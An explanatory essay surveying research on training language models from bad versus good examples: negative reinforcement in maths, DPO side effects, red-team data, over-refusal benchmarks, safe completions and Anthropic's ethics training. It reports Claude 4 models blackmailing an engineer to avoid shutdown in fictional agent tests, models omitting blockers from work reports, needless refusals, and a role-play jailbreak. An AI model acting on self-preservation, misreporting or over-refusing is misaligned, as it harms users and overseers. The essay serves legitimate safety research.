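Suppose Alice has three apples, buys two more and gives one to a friend, and a model has to say how many she has left. It spreads its probability over five answers. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out what a penalty does in this situation. If the model gives a wrong answer $y$, the score $z_v$ of each possible answer $v$ changes in proportion to

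$$\Delta z_v \propto \begin{cases} -\pi_y(1-\pi_y) & \text{if } v = y \\ \pi_v\,\pi_y & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi_v$ is the probability the model currently gives to $v$. The wrong answer's score falls, and every other score rises in proportion to how likely the model already thought that answer was. Rewarding a right answer reverses the signs. The table shows one step of size 5 in each direction.

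| Answer | Before | After penalising "5" | After rewarding "4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (wrong) | 40% | 11.5% | 16.5% |
| 4 (right) | 30% | 52.2% | 64.5% |
| 6 (wrong) | 15% | 19.3% | 9.0% |
| 3 (wrong) | 10% | 11.7% | 6.5% |
| 1 (wrong) | 5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |

The penalty made the right answer much more likely, although nothing in the training identified it as right. This happened because "4" was already the model's second most likely answer. If training removed "5" completely and divided its 40% among the other answers in exact proportion to their existing probabilities, "4" would end up at 50%.

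The reward raised the probability of the right answer more, but it also lowered the probability of all the others. That is harmless here, but a longer problem may have several valid solutions, and rewarding one of them makes the rest less likely.

### Training on mistakes alone

Zhu and colleagues tested this on two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, using 7,500 competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answers. Negative-only training only penalised wrong solutions, and positive-only training only rewarded right ones. For comparison, the researchers also ran PPO and GRPO, two algorithms that use both right and wrong solutions. GRPO scores each solution relative to the others for the same problem.

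They measured success with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ are right, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over the problems. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts scores 0.4% on it at pass@1 and 100% at pass@256. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B include AIME 2025, a much harder competition.

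| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Right solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |

With one attempt per problem on MATH, training only on mistakes scored within a point of full training. It also preserved the model's ability to find a solution over many attempts, which training only on correct answers reduced. The lead over GRPO on AIME at pass@256 is less impressive than it looks, because it amounts to one problem out of 30.

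Qwen3-4B can reason at length before answering, but the researchers switched that mode off. Negative-only training then raised its MATH score to 94.0%, almost the 94.5% it gets with the mode on. Positive-only training did not improve the score. The model evidently already had the ability, and penalising its mistakes was enough to bring it out.

This method avoids the quick collapse of plain gradient ascent partly because the model trains on its own current mistakes, so the penalty for a mistake stops once the model stops making it. Performance still declined noticeably after hundreds of steps. A version that also rewarded correct solutions, at a tenth of the penalty's weight, had no such decline and matched PPO's 76.6% on MATH.

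The experiment shows that a model can learn a lot from mistakes, but it doesn't show that using them saves money. The program needs the right answer to mark a solution wrong, and the model has to write all eight solutions before anyone knows which to discard. The right solutions therefore come with the wrong ones at no extra cost.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Both of those models were already unusually good at mathematics. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a general Qwen model and one of Meta's Llama models, and added logic puzzles that neither model could solve. In the table, "Both" refers to DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

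| Model and test | Before | Wrong only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 40.8% | 68.7% | 70.3% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | 1.5% | 1.5% | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 32.5% | 36.9% | 35.7% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, puzzles | 0.8% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 21.0% |

On the puzzles, the models learned nothing from wrong solutions but a great deal from the few right ones they happened to find. The apple question shows why. If "4" had started at 1%, removing "5" completely would have raised it only to 1.7%, and most of the freed probability would have gone to other wrong answers. With five possible answers, three more penalties would rule out the rest, but a logic puzzle can have thousands of possible answers.

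Wu and colleagues conclude that negative-only training works when the model already fits the task, which they judge by its pass@k score before training. The Llama maths result complicates this, because they class Llama as a poor fit for the task, yet wrong solutions helped it slightly more than right ones. Llama solved about a third of those problems before training, so lowering the probability of a wrong answer could often raise that of a right one.

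Much of Qwen's improvement may not depend on knowing which solutions are wrong. Negative-only training raised its maths score by 28 points, but Wu and colleagues found that random rewards also raised it by 17 points, to 57.5%. Other researchers have suggested that Qwen had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, it could complete the rest word for word 21% of the time. But random rewards also helped on a set of invented arithmetic operations that showed no sign of memorisation, so Wu and colleagues think familiarity with the type of task matters more.

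Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained three models on a different set of maths problems and found that all three needed both kinds of solution:

- Qwen2.5-7B-Math improved with either kind alone, but less than with both.
- A Qwen model that had already learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, got worse with either kind alone.
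- With only right solutions, Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without working them out. With only wrong ones, it made no steady progress and drifted into garbled text.

Tang and colleagues got their best results on new problems when right solutions had half the weight of wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues had given right solutions a tenth of the weight of wrong ones. The best ratio evidently varies, but both results support giving more weight to wrong solutions while keeping some right ones.

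Bad examples may also affect a model differently when they are paired with good ones. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked at each stage of training whether the bad examples pushed the model towards the answers it eventually gave. In negative-only training with NPO, they did so throughout. In DPO, on prompts from a different dataset, they pushed the model away from those answers at first and towards them only later. On prompts like the ones in training, nearly all of the push towards the eventual answers came from the chosen examples. In PPO and GRPO, the penalties mostly counteracted the rewards, which may keep the model trying alternatives. A developer therefore can't use a negative-only experiment to estimate how much the rejected answer in a comparison pair contributes.

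### Ten times the effect, for a while

The strongest result in favour of bad examples comes from multiple-choice tests. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, used school science questions such as "Which substance is a compound?", where the right answer is table salt and one of the wrong options is salt water. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral, to imitate right answers and another copy to imitate wrong ones. To answer a question $q$, the combined system picks the option $a$ with the highest value of

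$$\log p^{+}(a \mid q) - \log p^{-}(a \mid q),$$

where $p^{+}$ is the probability from the copy that learned right answers and $p^{-}$ the probability from the other. An option wins if it looks much more like a right answer than a wrong one.

Training a copy of the model on all 6,615 right answers raised accuracy from 60% to 66%. Adding a second copy, trained on wrong answers, raised it to 81%. Most of that gain came from increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 points, whereas doubling the number of right answers typically added less than one. Hamdan and Yuret estimate that between 64 and 256 examples, a wrong answer improved accuracy about ten times as much as a right one. The combined system did almost as well when the first copy was replaced with the original model, which hadn't been trained on any of the right answers.

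Hamdan and Yuret think the training brought out knowledge the model already had, because a hundred or so wrong answers can't contain the science needed for 1,172 other questions. The second copy may instead have learned how exam writers phrase wrong options, which would help only on this test. Ordinary training on bad examples penalises the wrong answers, but in this method one copy imitates them and the system subtracts the result. This means the system can't easily write text of its own.

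Even so, the sudden jump matters for costs, and an average over the whole dataset would not show it. A developer might reasonably pay ten times as much for the hundredth bad example as for the hundredth good one, and far less for the thousandth.

### Near misses teach more and cost more

Hamdan and Yuret also varied how plausible the wrong answers were. Some came from the same question, some from other science questions, and some from an unrelated test, so the "answer" to the question about compounds might be "is playing the piano". Plausible wrong answers helped most, raising accuracy about 15 points above the 66% from right answers alone. Unrelated ones still raised it by about 4 points, to 70%.

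Plausible mistakes are harder to obtain. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to produce maths solutions that look sound but reach a wrong answer. They rewarded the model for wrong answers, and rewarded it more if a scoring model and a judge model also rated its reasoning highly. They then used DPO to train three models already trained with reinforcement learning, pairing right solutions with either these plausible wrong solutions or ordinary wrong ones. The figures are averages over seven tests.

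| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary mistakes | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.4% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 28.3% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% | 24.0% | 24.8% |

The near misses helped by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, and some of that gain could be chance. The ordinary mistakes lowered all three averages, one by almost four points. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) gives a possible reason, based on models that handle images as well as text. It traces the squeezing effect in DPO to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model is already unlikely to produce.

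The most useful bad examples are also the ones a hurried reviewer would approve. In one case from Di and colleagues, their scoring model gave a near miss 3.34, the correct solution 3.21, and an ordinary mistake −3.13. Ordinary mistakes tended to contain obvious logical errors. The near misses more often applied a wrong fact or theorem in an otherwise coherent argument, and finding the error takes someone who knows the subject and reads every step.

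If a reviewer paid $50 an hour rejects an obvious mistake in 30 seconds but needs ten minutes to find the flaw in a near miss, the labels cost $0.42 and $8.33. A model would have to learn more than 20 times as much from the near miss to make it the better value. In Hamdan and Yuret's test, a model learned about four times as much from plausible answers as from unrelated text. On those figures, obvious mistakes are the better value. But they would not be worth using, even for free, with a model like the smaller Qwen, which ordinary mistakes made worse.

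Computing can replace some of this labour. Di and colleagues needed an answer key, a scoring model and a reinforcement-learning run to produce near misses. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a simpler method that needs no answer key. The model drafts a solution, then uses the draft to write itself an instruction designed to cause flawed reasoning on that problem.

### Penalties that also hit good answers

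Penalizing a near miss can also make the right answer less likely, because the two are similar. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They used DPO to try to teach a small model, OLMo-1B, to answer "No" instead of "Never" when asked whether it agreed with a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" became much more likely.

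The cause lies in how the model represents words. Each word $z$ has a list of numbers, $W_z$, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. In the simplest case, training changes the log-probability of every other word in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}} \rangle,$$

plus an amount that is the same for all of them. The brackets measure how closely two lists point in the same direction. "No" and "Never" share the idea of refusal, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of it. What remains can point towards "Yes".

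Safety training meant only to teach a model to refuse unsafe prompts can make it refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two replies to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then ranked the replies with a judge model that rated refusals higher. The model was already fairly safe, so in more than 70% of pairs both replies were refusals. DPO on these pairs cut its refusal rate on the same prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%.

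Training on only the 5% of pairs whose replies differed most, by a measure of the model's internal representations, prevented the drop. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well. If people judged the pairs at $1.67 each, a usable pair would cost about $33 if the developer kept 5%, as much as an everyday written answer, and about $11 if the developer kept 15%.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found a milder form of the problem in GRPO. After one training step on a maths problem, the model's correct solutions sometimes became only slightly more likely, or even less likely. The wrong solutions to those problems were often nearly correct, or had the correct answer in the wrong format, so penalising them also penalised good steps.

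Dropping the penalties entirely lowered average performance by 1.3%. Deng and colleagues got better results by weakening the penalty only on the tokens that most reduced the probability of correct solutions. They tested this on models with up to 3 billion parameters. Their method also requires correct solutions to the same problem for comparison, which a developer who collects only failures won't have.

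### Learning from text that training punished

To train against an output, a developer has to put it in the training data. This is a risk if the output contains a leaked password or describes a security flaw. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) tested whether a model could later use information it had seen only in punished examples.

Roger used Pythia-160M, a very small model, and 2,560 made-up passwords of 16 tokens, each token drawn from 26 possibilities. DPO taught the model to avoid all of these passwords after the word "regular". Further training taught it to produce 95% of them after the word "reverse". It saw the other 5% only as outputs to avoid. Yet after "reverse", the probability it gave their tokens peaked at about 13% above chance, roughly 4.3% instead of 3.8%. The result held on average over eight runs.

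A whole password became about seven times as likely as a random guess, but with more than $10^{22}$ possibilities, the model would still almost never produce it. The effect also depended on an artificial setup in which Roger used the two prefixes and froze half of the network during the first DPO stage, and only some Pythia models showed it. But the result disproves the assumption that a model can't learn to produce something from examples that only punish it for doing so. Roger also points out that someone who can see a model's probabilities could look for tokens that are suspiciously unlikely. Removing secrets from bad examples before training is a sensible precaution, but it adds work beyond quickly flagging a response as bad.

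### From mathematics to conduct

Cheng treats the success of negative-only training in mathematics as evidence that alignment should rely on prohibitions too. Cheng also predicts that if models improve mainly by learning what not to say, better models will give shorter, denser answers. Tang and colleagues found that in mathematics, training on wrong solutions made answers longer, while training on right ones made them shorter. This finding doesn't support the prediction, but it isn't a direct test, because long answers to maths problems may simply contain more reasoning.

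A larger difficulty is that conduct has no answer key. A wrong sum is wrong regardless of the model's other attempts, but when a reward model scores replies, training usually subtracts the batch's average score, as Zhu and colleagues explain. Whether a reply counts as a good or bad example then depends on the other replies in its batch. If the advice to buy earplugs scores 5, it is rewarded when the batch averages 3 and penalized when the batch averages 7. Zhu and colleagues tested only right-or-wrong rewards and leave open whether their results hold for subjective tasks.

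The results should carry over best to behavior that a program or a narrow rule can check, such as keeping to a format, provided the model already behaves well some of the time. A developer can test whether it does by sampling a few dozen replies. If none is acceptable, the results on logic puzzles suggest that penalties alone will achieve little.

Negative-only training did best in mathematics at preserving a wide range of answers. That variety is useful there because one right solution in 256 attempts can be enough, and a program can pick it out. Variety is no advantage when an attacker keeps asking a dangerous question, such as how to poison a dog, because a single harmful reply can be enough. A model that gives a harmful reply 1% of the time has a 92% chance of giving at least one in 256 independent attempts. For such requests, the developer wants the narrower range of answers that comes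 from rewarding one good reply.

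## Which behaviours are specified well when bad examples dominate

Bad examples specify a behaviour well when a single output clearly shows the fault and avoiding that fault is most of what the developer wants. This is true of a recipe for dog poison, since the developer mainly wants the model not to print it. But if a developer marks a clumsy reply to a grieving widow as bad, the model still has very little guidance on what to write, because most of the other replies it might give her are clumsy too.

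| Behaviour | What a reviewer needs in order to see the fault | What a flag leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | The output and sometimes the request | Little, except how to decline |
| Factual error | The output and the right answer | Which other answer is right |
| Tone | Often many outputs side by side | What tone to use instead |
| Borderline judgement | The whole conversation and some idea of who is asking | Where the line runs and what to say near it |
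| Omission | A record of what the model did or knew | What to mention and when |

Forbidden content is the easiest case to specify with bad examples. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) found that recognising a harmful request takes very few of them. The study used a detector that measured how far a model's internal representation of a prompt lay from its representations of ordinary requests for help. Given one harmful prompt and one ordinary one, the detector picked out the harmful one about 85% of the time with no harmful examples to learn from, and 94% of the time with ten.

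Factual errors are harder to flag because an answer that contains them can still look good. In one test, Anthropic's researchers wrote two replies to a question about American presidential elections. One admitted ignorance and suggested Google. The other was long and well organised but gave the total number of electors as 270, the number needed to win, instead of 538. Preference models trained on crowdworkers' choices strongly favoured the long answer. The crowdworkers also often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

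A fault in tone may not lie in any single output. At one stage, Bai and colleagues' models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A reviewer who saw one of these replies might well approve it. The problem becomes obvious only when the models give the same advice to someone with a minor complaint, such as a late parcel.

When a model leaves out something it should have mentioned, its text contains nothing to flag. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models did worse than their predecessor on two tests of whether a model mentions an obstacle that blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this failure "blocker deception". A reviewer who reads only the model's final message sees an account of finished work, and needs the log of what the model did to recognise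 the message as a bad example. Even with the log, flagging the message doesn't show which of many small obstacles deserve a mention. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

### A question about painkillers

Suppose a user makes a borderline request by writing, "The normal dose of paracetamol isn't touching my toothache. How much can I take at once?" Most people who ask this want to stop the pain, but a few may be thinking about an overdose. Someone with a bad toothache can also take a dangerous amount by accident.

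A developer collects four bad replies:

| Reply marked as bad | What it rules out | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| "Double it, you'll be fine." | Encouraging a dangerous dose | Refusing, lecturing or inventing another number |
| "I can't give medical advice." | A flat refusal | The same refusal in more words |
| A list of suicide helplines and nothing else | Assuming that the user is suicidal | Ignoring the risk altogether |
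| The limit on the packet, without asking what the user has already taken | This particular reply | Asking the question but leaving out the limit |

Flagging a reply for an omission can also discourage what the reply got right. The fourth reply's only fault is a missing question, but flagging it also makes the model less likely to state the correct limit, which the user needed.

Now suppose a nurse writes a demonstration. In it, the assistant tells the user to stay within the limit on the packet and warns that many cold remedies contain paracetamol, which counts towards that limit. The assistant asks how much the user has taken today and says to get urgent medical help if the amount is over the limit, even if they feel well. It then suggests asking a pharmacist about other painkillers and seeing a dentist about the tooth.

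This one reply shows whether to state the limit, what to ask and how worried to sound. But it doesn't show what should change if the user is 14, has liver disease or said earlier that they didn't want to be alive, or which parts of the reply matter. A model could copy the warning about cold remedies into every answer about tablets, or drop it as unimportant, because the nurse never explained why it was there.

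More examples would fill some of these gaps. A second demonstration could show how to answer the user in despair, and a bad example could show that user receiving the first answer unchanged. This bad example is useful because it shows when a good answer the model already has stops being appropriate.

### How red-team data taught avoidance

Bai and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to train one model to be both helpful and harmless. At each turn, their red teamers, like those of Ganguli and colleagues, continued the conversation from the more harmful reply, while workers who asked for ordinary help continued from the better one. Helpful conversations therefore tended to improve as they went on, and red-team conversations tended to get worse.

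At each turn, a tester who wants to poison the neighbour's dog chooses the more compliant reply, so by the third turn the model is already halfway to helping. The resulting data has plenty of comparisons between a dangerous reply and a slightly less dangerous one, but hardly any in which the model, well into such a conversation, talks the tester out of the plan. Bai and colleagues called a model with this skill a "hostage negotiator", and wrote that their dataset "only tells models what *not* to do".

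A model can score very well on this kind of data by refusing, which is easier to learn than being useful. During training, the model's harmlessness scores rose to the upper end of the range in the human data, while its helpfulness scores stayed within the usual range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

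They also advised other developers to have red teamers pick the better reply instead of the worse one, which would take the same number of clicks and produce examples of skilful replies later in the conversation. However, in early versions of the experiment, workers who had to both provoke harm and choose the least harmful reply sometimes got confused and labelled the wrong one.

The models that Ganguli and colleagues found hardest to attack seemed evasive for a similar reason. Software showed only the replies that scored as least harmful, so if evasive replies score best, users get evasive replies. Yao and colleagues' blank replies are the extreme case. Cheng accepts that helpfulness may be hard to specify with prohibitions.

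A further experiment by Bai and colleagues is weaker evidence against bad examples than it looks. They trained preference models on different mixtures of helpfulness and red-team comparisons, each totalling 42,000. A model trained only on red-team data did significantly worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply, and one trained only on helpfulness data did significantly worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply. Both kinds of data paired a chosen reply with a rejected one, so the experiment varied the requests and the question that workers answered, not whether the examples were good or bad.

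The conflict was also milder in larger models. When the researchers gave the red-team data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Today's models are far more capable than either, so they may separate the two goals even more easily.

### Measuring over-refusal

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains how over-refusal arises using the example "How to kill a python process", a programmer's question about stopping a program. Because the question contains the phrase "how to kill a python", a model may start refusing it when developers strengthen the model's refusal of toxic prompts.

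Benchmarks measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that look harmful. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models on one of them, OR-Bench, and found rates from 0.26% to 40.70%. Llama-3-8B declined to create a website because it would feature "debatable content". Many of the other needless refusals involved persuasion, political disagreement or socially sensitive subjects.

Across models, the rate of over-refusal was almost unrelated to how often they complied with harmful requests (a correlation of −0.032). Several models hardly ever complied with harmful requests, but their over-refusal rates varied widely. So a model doesn't have to over-refuse to be safe. However, we can't tell by comparing finished models whether the worst ones trained on more bad examples, because they also differ in size, age and almost everything else.

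Needless refusals can return with newer kinds of input. *AOR-Bench* (2026) used harmless queries that seem harmful to test models that accept audio. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.80% of them and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.40%. Every model refused less on average when it also received a written description of the background, so missing context seems to be part of the cause. These rates aren't comparable with those from OR-Bench, since each benchmark uses prompts chosen to cause needless refusals.

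A simple count of refusals also does not distinguish between very different replies. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-level scale, where level 1 is a direct answer, level 2 covers hedging and partial help, and level 5 covers replies that scold the user, refuse even safe related requests or end the conversation. To reduce refusals, the method adds a reward for good answers to harmless prompts that a model might wrongly avoid. This reward averages a helpfulness score with a judge's verdict on whether the model refused.

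Leading developers now report much lower rates of over-refusal. Anthropic found "very low rates" in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, on subjects such as user wellbeing and bias. But the same evaluation found that the model's replies to people discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse in some ways. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the instructions that Claude receives in Anthropic's own app.

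Some needless refusals now come from separate filters rather than the model's own training. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it said its cybersecurity classifiers would still block some harmless or borderline uses as a precaution, though with fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. Better training examples for the model wouldn't remove those refusals.

### From refusals to safe completions

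In August 2025, OpenAI described a new approach to safety training that it had used for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier models learned either to help fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. They gave the older model o3 two requests for the same calculations about igniting a firework material from a distance. o3 fully answered the request written in neutral technical language but refused the other, which was only slightly more suspicious.

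Refusal training uses good examples, since a refusal is an output the developer wants. But it uses almost the same good example for every harmful request, and gives the model no practice at answering the safe part of a question.

Safe-completion training begins with demonstrations of three kinds of reply. The model learns to answer harmless questions directly, to give general information when the details would be dangerous, and to refuse with reasons and alternatives when it can't safely help. Reinforcement learning then gives each reply the reward

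$$r = h \times s,$$

where $s$ is a safety score from 0 to 1 and $h$ is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. A reply can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. The next table applies the formula to the toothache question, with made-up scores.

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Double it, you'll be fine." | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| "I can't give medical advice." | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
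| The packet limit alone | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| The nurse's advice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

The dangerous reply still scores 0, as it would under a prohibition. But the formula also gives different scores to two perfectly safe replies, the refusal and the nurse's advice. A blank page would score 0 because it helps nobody.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two models that differed only in the kind, not the amount, of safety training. An automatic grader scored the models' replies to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Safe completions made replies safer on dual-use prompts, which could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Safety stayed about the same elsewhere, except for a small drop on malicious requests for help with illegal acts. On malicious prompts, the helpfulness of the safe replies rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, mainly because the model offered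 warnings and alternatives instead of a bare refusal.

People then compared replies to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour. They didn't see OpenAI's safety policy and used their own judgement.

| Models compared | Measure | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | Replies rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair | Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Replies rated safe | 85% | 90% |
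| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also less serious. On prompts about dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 was a newer and more capable model, so safe completions may explain only part of that difference, but the controlled pair showed a shift in the same direction.

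This experiment changed what counts as a good reply, in both the demonstrations and the reward, but didn't vary the proportion of good and bad examples. It is relevant here because refusal training specifies the desired reply in about as little detail as a prohibition does, and a fuller description made replies more helpful without a general loss of safety.

OpenAI still uses safe completions. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate tests of them for users under 18 and for agentic tasks. In its safety overview for the same model, OpenAI says it also trained Astra to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. The flag gives the model information about the user that the text of a borderline request often lacks.

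### Who chooses what the examples cover

A red team can only correct faults in situations that somebody thinks to test. About 50 workers made about 80% of the attacks collected by Ganguli and colleagues, so the dataset largely reflects what those people thought of. The most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying and cheating. The researchers saw no requests for harmful code, such as a program to knock a website offline, even though the models had been trained partly on Python.

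The researchers also attacked the models and found methods that the crowdworkers had missed. One was to ask the model to play a malevolent character. In "4chan mode", named after a notoriously offensive web forum, the model produced offensive text. When reviewers sorted a sample of the crowdworkers' attacks by subject, they often had to use the label "other", which counts against Cheng's idea that a developer can list the prohibitions.

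The good examples were no more varied than the bad ones. Bai and colleagues found that about 20 workers had produced 80% of their data, including the conversations about ordinary help. The ordinary-help conversations also contained very little code, because nobody had asked the workers to test coding and most of them probably couldn't judge it.

Paying professionals didn't solve this. Bai and colleagues hired experienced writers to compose nearly ideal conversations, but many of the writers' prompts were what the researchers called "softball questions", such as a vague request to explain fracking. Crowdworkers preferred the model's replies to the writers' 56% of the time. Unlike red teamers, who have a reason to look for hard questions, writers who choose their own may pick easy ones.

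A gap in the examples doesn't always cause failure. Training on conversations made Bai and colleagues' larger models better at writing Python, though the data contained almost no code. Those models had already trained on a lot of Python, and learning to follow instructions probably helped them use what they knew.

Anthropic's Claude 4 models show the opposite result. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the relevant training for these models was chat without tools. That had been enough for a chatbot, but in fictional tests where the model acted as an agent and could read and send emails, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

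Kutasov and colleagues concluded that such behaviour came mostly from a gap in the training, rather than from training that had accidentally rewarded it. The model seemed to treat the test as the start of a dramatic story and to continue it as an AI in science fiction might. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

### Teaching Claude why

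The team first had Claude generate thousands of situations like those in its tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Each situation gave an AI a tempting but unethical way to reach its goal, and the team kept about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude did not take it. Supervised fine-tuning on these transcripts reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned behaviour across the tests only from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts with Anthropic's preference model worked even worse.

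They then generated the replies again with additional instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed those instructions before training. In the new replies, the model resisted the same kinds of temptation but more often discussed the ethics of the choice. The best version reduced the rate to about 3%.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Misaligned behaviour |
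|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Situations like the test, temptation resisted | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with ethical reasons | 29 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

In the last dataset, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid wants to let software respond to attacks without waiting for human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold for this, but suggests ways to speed up approval and explains why the people responsible for the grid should make the decision. These conversations look nothing like a test in which an AI agent has a chance to blackmail someone, yet training on them matched the best result from test-like data with about 1/28 as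 much text.

Most of the benefit came from the last step in making the advice, when Claude compared each reply with the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote it. Without that step, the rate was 19%. The unrevised replies were also good examples, written under instructions to follow the constitution, so labelling an answer "good" was not enough to make it useful.

Training on situations like the test also made the test less useful for detecting a wider problem, because it lowered the test score but not the rate of misaligned behaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such situations and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The experimental model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour.

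Training on two other kinds of good example also improved behaviour on the tests. The first was documents about Claude's constitution, written to resemble blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. The second was stories about AIs that behave well, many of them about ordinary difficult conversations and none aimed at the blackmail test. A large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the improvement persisted after reinforcement learning.

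Using a model to write the data let the team plan its coverage in a way that 20 crowdworkers couldn't. Claude listed about 100 types of document, divided them into several thousand subtypes and wrote several documents for each. It still fell back on habits, and the instructions had to forbid it from using certain names, including Chen, Sarah and Emily. A developer could plan and generate attacks just as systematically and cheaply, so this advantage isn't specific to good examples.

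Variety helped even when it was irrelevant to the task. Kutasov and colleagues took chat exercises in which users made harmful requests, and added descriptions of tools the model never needed and more varied instructions. Scores on the agent tests then improved slightly faster during reinforcement learning.

It would be easy to cite all this as proof that good examples beat bad ones, but none of these comparisons changed the sign of the examples:

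| Comparison | What changed |
|---|---|
| Resisting temptation with or without ethical discussion | The reasons given |
| Advice or test-like situations | Who faces the dilemma, the format, the revision step and the amount of text |
| Advice with or without the final rewrite | How closely the reply follows the constitution |
| Constitution documents or the same content as chat | The format |
| Chat exercises with or without tool descriptions | The variety of settings |

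The first comparison is the most informative about prohibitions. Training treated the original transcripts as good examples, but a judge had approved them because the AI in them didn't do something wrong, and they achieved little. The version with reasons did much better, even when the researchers limited every dataset to 8,000 transcripts. To test the effect of using bad examples instead of good ones, they would have needed to train another copy of the model on transcripts of blackmail marked as bad, with and without an explanation of what was wrong. Bad examples with an explanation might also have generalised better than those with only a label.

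The results also come from a single company, mostly from its smaller and mid-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure why the stories work, and they say that Claude Opus 4.5's score of zero on the tests doesn't guarantee that it would behave safely in every situation.

Good examples can also leave a model's values unspecified. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same training on good behaviour. The models could end up with different values. A model could likewise learn from the nurse's reply about paracetamol to protect the user's health, or to protect the company from blame. Both aims lead to the same advice about a toothache, but they might lead to different replies when someone asks how to take an illegal drug more safely.
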